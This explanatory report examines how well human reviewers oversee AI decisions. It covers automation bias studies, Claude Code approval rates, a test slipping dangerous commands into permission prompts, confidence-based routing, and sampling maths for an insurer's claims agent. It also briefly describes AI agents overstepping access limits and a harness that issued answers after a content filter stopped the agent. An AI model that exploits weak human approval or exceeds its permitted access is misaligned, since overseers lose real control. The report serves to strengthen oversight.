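An average over all cases doesn't show how well reviewers do when the AI is wrong, which is when the insurer needs them most. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

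| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column shows the share of errors each group corrected, and even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to clinics, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The comparison between groups is more useful to the insurer than the exact numbers, since it suggests that experienced people correct more errors but still miss many.

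A smaller experiment found a stronger effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the AI may still slightly affect very experienced readers.

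An insurer could therefore send its hardest refusals to its most experienced staff. It would also need to keep training people to that level, because a new reviewer who has only checked an agent's proposals may never learn to assess a claim herself.

### Biased advice about people

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

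About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make people more sceptical of the generic AI. They followed both systems about equally, and neither very closely. When an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Even so, the advice changed who they selected. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. They stopped doing so with the fair AI and discriminated against women with the generic one.

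So the reviewers lost much of the AI's accuracy and still passed on some of its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online to screen job applicants. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the four qualified applicants were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers made the fifth applicant clearly unqualified to check that participants were paying attention.

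Participants in a hiring study chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When simulated recommendations for well-paid jobs favoured only one group, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the bias was more moderate, modelled on how real language models rank résumés, their choices closely matched the recommendations. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them.

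The study's design may exaggerate the problem. Wilson and colleagues designed the four qualified applicants to be about equally good, so participants could save some effort by following the AI without choosing worse applicants. Participants also weren't professional recruiters and had nothing to lose from a bad choice. But choices between similar applicants are common in hiring.

It's hard to say why people followed the AI so much more closely here than in the European experiment. One possible reason is that the European participants had to state what they valued in an applicant before they saw any advice. They were also paid for picking well, whereas the Americans received a flat fee.

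*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced shortlists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Lists also tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more. These recruiters could look for candidates the AI would not have suggested, which someone who only approves or rejects a finished list can't do.

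### Approving what an agent wants to do

Some of the best field data on approvals comes from coding agents, because they can request permission dozens of times in one session. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

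An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers finds and reverses all 36 wrongful refusals in a week, while another reverses 36 refusals at random. Both approve 98% of the agent's proposals, but the one who guesses will on average catch fewer than one of the 36 errors. Telling the two reviewers apart requires an independent measure of which decisions were wrong.

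People may also supervise an agent in other ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. A developer who approves every command may still read all the code before using it. But this probably isn't common enough to explain the approvals. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

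Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see. Users review a plan once, before the work starts, and it covers something they understand and care about, whereas a permission request interrupts the work for approval of a single command.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

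The results warrant caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Those who clicked through 50 requests in a session might have been less careful from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. And Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

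Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners, but they also let it run without approvals more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with around ten sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic put the figure at more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

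Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones in the data. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions prevented any mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes a hypothesis for future studies to test, that developers who rely on interrupting the agent pay less attention to permission requests.

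Watching an agent helps only if its mistakes are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their heart rates changed.

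Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. When everything appeared to pass, they often missed the fault and were highly confident that the code was fine. Many checked it with general tests that couldn't have revealed that fault, and some found evidence of the problem but misread it. For the insurer, this means a reviewer's confidence and on-screen activity are both poor evidence that she has checked the right thing. D-5208 had the same kind of fault, because nothing on the screen showed that page 2 was missing.

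### Why rare errors are harder to spot

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and two colleagues, people missed 7% of the tools hidden in cluttered images when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later found a similar pattern among radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers when half the cases in a set had cancer, and 30% when the same cases were mixed into ordinary screening work.

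One cause is that people stop looking sooner if they rarely find anything. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they call something an error, which can be entirely reasonable. Suppose that each file gives the insurer's reviewer some level of suspicion. It averages 0 for sound refusals and 2 for wrongful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She reverses a refusal if her suspicion is above a threshold. If *p* is the share of refusals that are wrong, and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total, the best threshold is

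threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

The fraction is the number of sound refusals for each wrongful one. As it grows, a file that looks suspicious is more likely to contain a sound refusal.

| Share of refusals that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | False reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 3.6 | 5% | 0.01% |

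In every row, the reviewer is equally good at telling sound refusals from wrongful ones, yet her catch rate falls from 84% to 5%. The drop is steeper than in Wolfe's experiments, partly because real people don't adjust their thresholds perfectly. Missing an error may also matter more to them than raising a false alarm. If the insurer told its reviewer to treat a missed wrongful refusal as ten times worse than a false reversal, her best threshold at a 2% error rate would be 1.8 instead of 2.9. She would then catch 58% of the wrongful refusals, but the insurer would pay about 64 claims a week that it didn't owe.

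Experiments in which the system makes many errors can make reviewers look better at catching them than they would be at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this problem using a set of mammograms in which half the cases were cancers, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

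The effect also makes human review less productive as AI systems improve. Suppose a better agent cuts the insurer's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, so only 9 of the 1,800 weekly refusals are wrong. Using the catch rates in the table, the number of wrongful refusals that reach customers each week falls from about 30 to between 8 and 9. Customers are much better off, but the reviewers now catch only one error every 400 hours, compared with one every 29 hours before (about six in 180 hours of work).

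At that point, the insurer would do better to have people read fewer files with a higher rate of errors. If a simple rule, such as flagging any file with a missing page, picked out 90 refusals that included six of the nine errors, a reviewer using the best threshold would catch about two of those six errors in nine hours. The insurer would still have to sample the other 1,710 files to find out what the rule misses.

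### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two weren't on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, the system sent the claim to one of the company's doctors to deny. Insurance regulators generally expect a doctor to examine the case before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

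In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could sign off 50 denials at once in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test, but he appealed and eventually won. Few patients appeal, and according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% to do so.

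Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped doctors get paid faster for common, low-cost tests. The company also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That is a fair point, but a patient could still be left with the bill.

Cigna customers sued the insurer in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it left decisions on medical necessity to an algorithm. Their health plan gave those decisions to a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed, finding that the alleged practice would conflict with the plan's wording. At that stage, the judge assumes that the customers' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

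The 1.2-second review time is much stronger evidence that Cigna's reviewers weren't reading the files than a high rate of agreement with PxDx would have been. Reviewers might agree often because the system is usually right, but nobody can read a medical file that quickly. The figure doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Unlike many reviewers, Cigna's were qualified and had the authority to approve a claim, but this was of little use without time or the patient's records.

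### Green's case against relying on oversight

Some critics think requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that most rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. These policies let governments use algorithms for important decisions as long as a person oversees them, but people are generally bad at judging an algorithm's output and deciding when to override it.

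Green argues that rules requiring human review do harm beyond failing to catch errors. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can reassure the public by pointing to the person who checks it. Officials then have less reason to ask whether to use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, people blame the employee who approved the decision, while the managers who bought the system and the company that sold it escape responsibility.

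The insurer could easily treat reviewer 6 this way, since her name is on the refusal in D-5208. But other people wrote the agent's instructions and designed a screen that showed no warning, so disciplining her would not help the next customer whose document failed to convert.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public should be able to examine the justification and the evidence before the agency goes ahead. Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI Act in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW. The brief recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

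The experiments largely support Green on the main point. In the Joint Research Centre's study, changing the AI did more for fairness than having a professional make the final choice. But Green's argument is weaker against review that lets customers challenge a decision. A reviewer who catches few errors on her own may still be able to correct one when the customer sends her a missing page. The poor average results also don't rule out that people can oversee some systems well.

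### When review has helped

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's records.

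Independent information therefore seems to be the most important condition. It would also explain the result with the bird images, where people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. An independent first judgement may help for the same reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone before they saw the AI's output. They changed only 9.7% of their ratings after seeing it, and the share of suspicious cases they identified, as judged by a panel of experts, rose from 72% to 82%. Some of that improvement may have come from looking twice, since no comparison group took a second look without AI.

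Reviewers need enough time, as Cigna shows, but the evidence that extra minutes improve their decisions is weaker. Recruiters on the recruitment platform produced fairer lists when they deliberated longer, but they may deliberate longer over jobs that already attract a more balanced set of applicants. More time also wouldn't have helped reviewer 6 much unless she had opened the original report.

Feedback has better support, since it was part of the practice sessions that helped in Wolfe's later experiments. The European professionals also asked for it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The insurer's reviewers currently can't learn that they wrongly signed a refusal unless the customer appeals, and they probably don't find out even then, because a different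 team handles appeals. Sending each reversed decision back to the person who signed it would cost very little.

Real authority is harder to test in an experiment, because participants almost always have it. If the insurer's records show that reviewers often write that a refusal looks wrong but sign it anyway, or that managers regularly undo reviewers' reversals, the reviewers probably lack authority. In Allegheny County, staff resisted bad scores despite a partial limit on their authority, so reviewers with good information may cope with some restrictions.

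None of these experiments varied all four conditions together, so they don't show how much each adds to the others. The insurer also can't assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the same rate as radiologists or programmers. Their rate could be 20% or 80%, and the number of reviewers the company needs depends heavily on which it is.

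## Working out how much human review is enough

The insurer needs to know how many of the agent's errors its reviewers catch. It also has to decide whether the reviews are meant to correct individual errors, measure how often the agent is wrong, or give a person affected by a decision a fair hearing.

Each purpose requires reviewing different cases, and a different number of them. To correct errors, reviewers should look at the claims most likely to be wrong. To measure the error rate, they need a random sample, and a few hundred claims may be enough whether the agent handles ten thousand a week or a million. The number of hearings depends on how many customers ask for one, including customers whose claims the insurer's software had rated as safe.

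A single batch of reviews rarely does all of this well. A random sample of 300 from the week's 10,000 claims would include only about 6 of the 200 errors. If reviewers checked the 300 riskiest claims instead, they would learn very little about the other 9,700.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose reviewers look at *n* cases and the system got a share *p* of them wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate and *f* the false reversal rate, which is the share of right decisions that reviewers change.

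- The reviewers see *np* wrong decisions and correct *npc* of them.
- They see *n*(1 − *p*) right decisions and spoil *n*(1 − *p*)*f* of them.

Subtracting one from the other gives

net errors removed = *n*[*pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*]

The result is positive only if *pc* is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to

*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

With a catch rate of 60% and a false reversal rate of 1%, the break-even error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. Below that rate, reviewers wrongly reverse more decisions than they correct. For example, if 1% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers correct 60 of the 100 wrong decisions but wrongly reverse 99 of the 9,900 right ones.

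### Three ways to spend 300 hours

The insurer's ten reviewers can do 3,000 careful six-minute reviews a week, or spend 1.8 minutes on each of the 10,000 claims. The table is based on the assumptions that careful reviewers catch 60% of errors, hurried ones catch 20%, and both wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. Another assumption is that the insurer could choose 3,000 claims that contain 160 of the 200 errors. None of these rates was measured at a real insurer.

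| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Corrected | Added | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 60 | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| 3,000 well chosen | 160 | 96 | 28 | 68 |
| All 10,000, hurriedly | 200 | 40 | 98 | −58 |

Reviewing all 10,000 claims leaves the insurer with 258 errors instead of 200. To get down to 200, the hurried reviewers would have to catch 49% of the errors, which seems unlikely in under two minutes per claim.

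The results depend heavily on the assumptions, especially the false reversal rate. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | 3,000 at random | 3,000 well chosen | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 68 | −58 |
| False reversal rate of 0.2% | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| False reversal rate of 3% | −52 | 11 | −254 |
| Catch rates a third lower | −5 | 36 | −71 |
| Agent wrong on only 0.5% of claims | −21 | −6 | −90 |

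Choosing the claims well gives the best result in every row. Reviewing every claim reduces errors overall only if hurried reviewers very rarely change a right decision. This is possible, since people who skim may change almost nothing. In the last row, even the well-chosen 3,000 claims contain too few errors, so the insurer should review fewer. If it could find 300 claims containing 25 of the 50 errors, reviewing only those would remove about 12 errors.

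The starting assumptions are also fairly optimistic, because a reviewer who catches more errors usually also reverses more correct decisions. The imaginary reviewer with a suspicion threshold in the last section would catch only 37% of errors if she kept her false reversals to 1% of correct decisions. At those rates, 3,000 random reviews would add 7 errors, while 3,000 well-chosen ones would remove 31.

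Having a second person check each reversal would improve the review and take little extra time. Reviewers of the random 3,000 make about 65 reversals, so at six minutes each, the checks would take six and a half hours. If the second person undid half of the mistaken reversals and a tenth of the good ones, the net reduction in errors would rise from 7 to 18.

### When one error does more harm than another

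The formula so far treats a wrongful refusal and an unnecessary payment as equally bad, and reviewers' time as free. To drop both assumptions, let *a* be the harm from an error the reviewer could correct, *b* the harm from a false reversal and *k* the cost of one review. The value of the reviews is then

*n*[*pca* − (1 − *p*)*fb* − *k*]

and reviewing is worthwhile if *p* > (*fb* + *k*) / (*ca* + *fb*).

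The insurer's 1,800 proposed refusals include 36 wrongful ones, worth €2,000 each on average. Suppose a review takes six minutes at €40 an hour, so it costs €4. If the customer's losses count the same as the company's, the corrections are worth about €43,000 a week. False reversals cost €35,000 and the reviewers' time costs €7,000, so the net gain is less than €1,000.

The insurer may instead decide that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an unnecessary payment, because a family may go without a kitchen, while €2,000 makes little difference to the company. The same reviews are then worth about €87,000 a week, and the break-even error rate falls from just under 2% to about 0.7%. The case for reviewing every refusal therefore depends mostly on a moral judgement that data on reviewers can't settle.

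The result is different for routine payments. When the agent approves a payment by mistake, the insurer loses, say, €600. A reviewer who reverses a correct approval denies a claimant money they are owed, which counts as €1,800 of harm. A hundred random reviews would prevent €720 of losses, but they would cause about €1,760 of harm and cost €400. The insurer should therefore review these payments only where it has reason to think that at least 6% are wrong.

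The insurer's register of consequential events sends 1,800 refusals and 900 large payments to a person, chosen by how much harm an error could do. The agent is wrong on 2% of each kind, so those 2,700 decisions contain only 54 errors, and the register can't stand in for the well-chosen 3,000. To find 160 errors, the insurer would need signs that a particular claim is wrong, such as a missing page, conflicting dates or a low confidence score from the agent.

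### How many claims to sample

Measuring the error rate takes far fewer reviews, as long as the insurer picks the claims at random. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An insurer that checks 300 claims and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%.

As a general rule, the number of claims to check is 3 divided by the maximum error rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 (for 95% confidence) is almost exactly −3. For example, supporting a rate under 0.1% takes 3,000 claims with no errors. The total number of claims barely matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

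This assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, they find errors at a rate of *pc*, so the insurer has to divide the sample size by *c* as well.

| Share of errors the checkers catch | Error-free claims needed for "under 1%" | For "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 15,000 |

Checkers should therefore spend longer on each sampled claim than they would in ordinary review, and read the original documents. Checking 300 claims at 12 minutes each takes 60 hours, which the insurer could spread over four weeks. Supporting a rate under 0.1% would take at least 600 hours, so a supplier that advertises such a rate should be able to show a very large test.

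If the true error rate is 2%, the insurer will almost certainly find some errors in a sample of 300 from all claims. Finding six would suggest a rate between roughly 0.7% and 4.3%, which is too wide a range to tell a good month from a bad one. Finding 60 in a sample of 3,000 would narrow the range to about 1.5% to 2.6%. The sample of 300 would also include only about 54 refusals, so the insurer needs a separate sample of refusals to learn how often they are wrong.

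Estimates also go out of date. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a guide by consultants at the technology firm Thoughtworks, point out that a system may fail a test it passed the day before because the supplier quietly updated the model. If that happens in the second week of a four-week sample, the 300 claims cover two different agents. The guide recommends testing continuously and watching the trend, which is sensible, though Thoughtworks sells this kind of help.

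### Letting the AI's confidence choose

An obvious way to find doubtful claims is to ask the agent how sure it is. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, where one confidence cut-off produced very different amounts of review, the default setup flagged 36% of the answers. The unflagged answers matched the human coders' topic 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers. The flagged answers were therefore right only about 45% of the time and contained roughly two-thirds of the errors.

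That would be a useful signal, although about one in six unflagged answers still differed from the human coding. But when the model reasoned step by step, the cut-off flagged almost nothing, and the unflagged answers were right 68.7% of the time instead of 68.5%. An organisation that made this change to improve its answers could disable its review process without noticing.

Disagreement between runs is another possible signal. Yorke's eight setups gave conflicting labels to 291 of 1,199 questions. Sending those to a person would have covered just under half of the default setup's errors. On another 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label. The coders may be wrong on some of these, but all eight setups used the same model and probably make the same mistakes.

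A larger test comes from the AI company Scale AI. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a confidence cut-off below which a clinician would take over, and tested it on the other half.

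Two systems had almost the same accuracy on the first half, 72.8% for one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for one built on Anthropic's Sonnet 5. To reach a target of 76% with human help, the GPT-5.4 system had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, while the Sonnet 5 system had to send only 29.6% because its confidence scores were better at identifying its errors. Over 10,000 cases, that would be 960 fewer reviews, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores were essentially unrelated.

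Some confidence scores were too coarse to be useful. The system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only cut-off that met the researchers' selection rule sent every case to a person. Another system, GLM-5.2, needed review for 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2%, slightly above the target. Chatrath and colleagues still counted it as a failure, because with 375 test cases its true score could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

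No clinician reviewed anything in this test. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed clinicians would get 90% of the referred cases right, which is demanding. If half of the referred verdicts were wrong and clinicians changed 1% of the right ones to wrong, they would have to catch 81% of the errors to reach 90%, far more than the radiologists in the last section caught when they received wrong advice. If clinicians got only 70% of the referred cases right, the Sonnet 5 system would still have met the target but the GPT-5.4 system would not.

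Confidence also can't reveal a problem that the agent hasn't noticed. In D-5208, the agent had one page of a plumber's report that seemed clear enough, so it might well have stated 95%. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of failed agent runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a supplier's content filter had stopped the agent and the surrounding software had produced a final answer anyway. The agent hadn't written those answers, so it couldn't have expressed doubt about them. The insurer should combine confidence with simple checks, such as whether every page arrived and whether the agent finished its work.

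### An AI score that sets the number of readers

The best evidence for selective review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

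| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the others from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they include those the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of these cancers. There were 12% fewer, with a margin of error from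 35% fewer to 18% more, which is just within the limit.

This strongly supports spending a second reader's time where the risk is high, but a person still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that leaving low-scoring ones unread would be safe. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 to 10, so the extra cancers may have been found more because of those marks than because of how it divided the work. Only radiologists with over two years' experience could read alone. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

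The trial also shows that some errors do more harm than others. With AI support, radiologists called back 1,110 women, of whom 338 had cancer and 772 did not. Few people would say the reading did more harm than good, even though false alarms outnumbered the cancers found, because a missed cancer is far worse than an extra appointment. A recall also leads to more tests before any treatment, much like the second look at reversals.

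An AI score may be worst at finding the cases that people also miss. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but only 45% of those that appeared later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one, which raised the share of screening-found cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5% but left the share for later cancers at about 45%. If the insurer tests its routing only on errors its reviewers have already found, it will probably overestimate how well the routing works.

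So far, researchers have used old records to study leaving low-risk images to the AI alone. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which this approach could have cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A much larger trial of AI in screening began in England in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

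### Review everything, review some, or rely on rules

Some people want a person to review every consequential decision. Their best argument is that nobody can reliably predict which decisions are wrong, so reviewing only a selection leaves some applicants and customers protected only by the system's own checks. Full review also makes a named person responsible for each refusal, and the insurer's team currently has enough time to do it.

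The main objection to full review is that review gets worse as volume grows, and poor review can give the false reassurance Green warns about. Full review also gets harder to justify as agents improve. Even if the insurer counts a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as an unnecessary payment, reviewing every refusal stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.7% are wrong. If rare errors also make reviewers less alert, it stops being worthwhile at a higher error rate.

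Supporters of review by risk and uncertainty can cite the insurer's figures, in which the same 300 hours correct 96 errors instead of 36, and the only large randomised trial. But the approach depends on a reliable signal. Errors that look safe never reach a reviewer, and a small change of settings can ruin the signal even if the policy stays the same. The approach may also fail unevenly. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, half of those about public lands dropped out. An insurer's signal could likewise send one group of customers' cases to a reviewer far more often than another's.

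The remaining option is to let automated rules decide and have people review the results in aggregate. This suits small, frequent decisions such as the deductions for wear. A rule applies the same test to every claim throughout the day, and aggregate checks can find recurring errors that individual reviewers would miss. For routine payments, individual review may even increase harm, as the calculation above suggests.

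Aggregate review is limited because it comes after the decision, so it mostly helps later customers. Realistic tests of monitoring tools are also rare. Nirujan and colleagues warn that a model can get worse when its data changes, even if the usual technical measurements stay normal.

These positions can be combined, because each is strongest for a different kind of decision. The insurer can review all refusals, review the payments most likely to be wrong, and leave deductions for wear to rules and monthly checks. The positions still conflict over serious decisions that an AI system almost always gets right. For these decisions, selective review would probably prevent more harm for the same money, but only if the organisation keeps testing a random sample of the decisions its signal marked as safe. Without that sample, full review is safer, provided that reviewers have enough time to do it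 properly.

### The person the insurer wrongly refuses

Suppose the insurer replies to the customer in D-5208 that its agent is right 98% of the time. That figure is relevant to whether the insurer should use the agent at all. If human claims handlers were wrong 5% of the time, every customer, including her, would have had a better chance of a correct decision with the agent. No affordable process is free of errors, and money spent on perfecting one decision can't be spent on others.

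But the figure doesn't address her complaint, which is that the plumber's report describes a sudden burst. The insurer can check that in a few minutes, and the average is no reason to skip the check. The average may also not describe her risk. In the earlier example of hard and straightforward refusals, the agent was wrong on 2% of refusals overall but on 11% of those with long or badly scanned documents. A customer in that group faces more than five times the average risk, and she may be in it only because her plumber has an old scanner.

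A low error rate can therefore justify automating a decision, but it can't replace a hearing for someone who disputes the result. People whom the insurer rightly refused deserve a hearing too, so the number of reversed decisions is a poor measure of whether hearings are worthwhile. A customer who loses should at least learn which fact the insurer based its refusal on and have a chance to respond to it.

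At a hearing, someone who didn't sign the refusal should also read the customer's evidence and give reasons, rather than just look at the same screen again. Darapaneni and colleagues add that a speed target must not make overruling the system bad for a reviewer's career, and that training should include cases the system is known to have got wrong.

If 5% of the 1,800 customers refused each week ask for a hearing and each hearing takes half an hour, the insurer needs 45 hours a week for hearings. It can't rely on them to find its errors, because most people don't appeal. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 36 wrongful refusals a week would stop about 22. If a quarter of the other 14 customers appealed and won, the insurer would still wrongly refuse about 11 people a week, or more than 500 a year.

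One way to divide the team's 300 hours between all three purposes would be as follows.

| Work | Cases a week | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every proposed refusal | 1,800 | 6 | 180 |
| Review the payments most likely to be wrong | 600 | 6 | 60 |
| Hear customers who dispute a refusal | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| Check a random sample of all decisions | 75 | 12 | 15 |

Under this plan, automated rules would release some payments above €5,000 that a person releases now, so the risk owner would have to approve the change. The plan also uses every available hour. When a reviewer is ill or a storm doubles the number of appeals, the insurer should cut the payment reviews first, because it can afford to lose the money from a mistaken payment.

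## Testing whether the controls work in operation

The insurer's plan for its reviewers' 300 hours assumes that they catch 60% of errors, that no refusal goes out without a signature and that the records show who signed. The insurer won't know whether these assumptions are true until someone tests them. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a way to stop AI agents that overstep their limits, and separates what designers intend a safeguard to do from what engineers have measured. Ahn's own safeguard is still a design, with no measurements so far.

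### Attempting forbidden actions

The most direct way to test access limits is to try something they forbid. The insurer already has a list of forbidden pairs of actions, so a tester can work through it using temporary accounts and harmless transactions, such as a €1 payment between two of the company's own bank accounts. She might log in as the model owner, enter a new threshold and try to approve it. She should then try again through an assistant acting for the same person, because the insurer could easily overlook that route.

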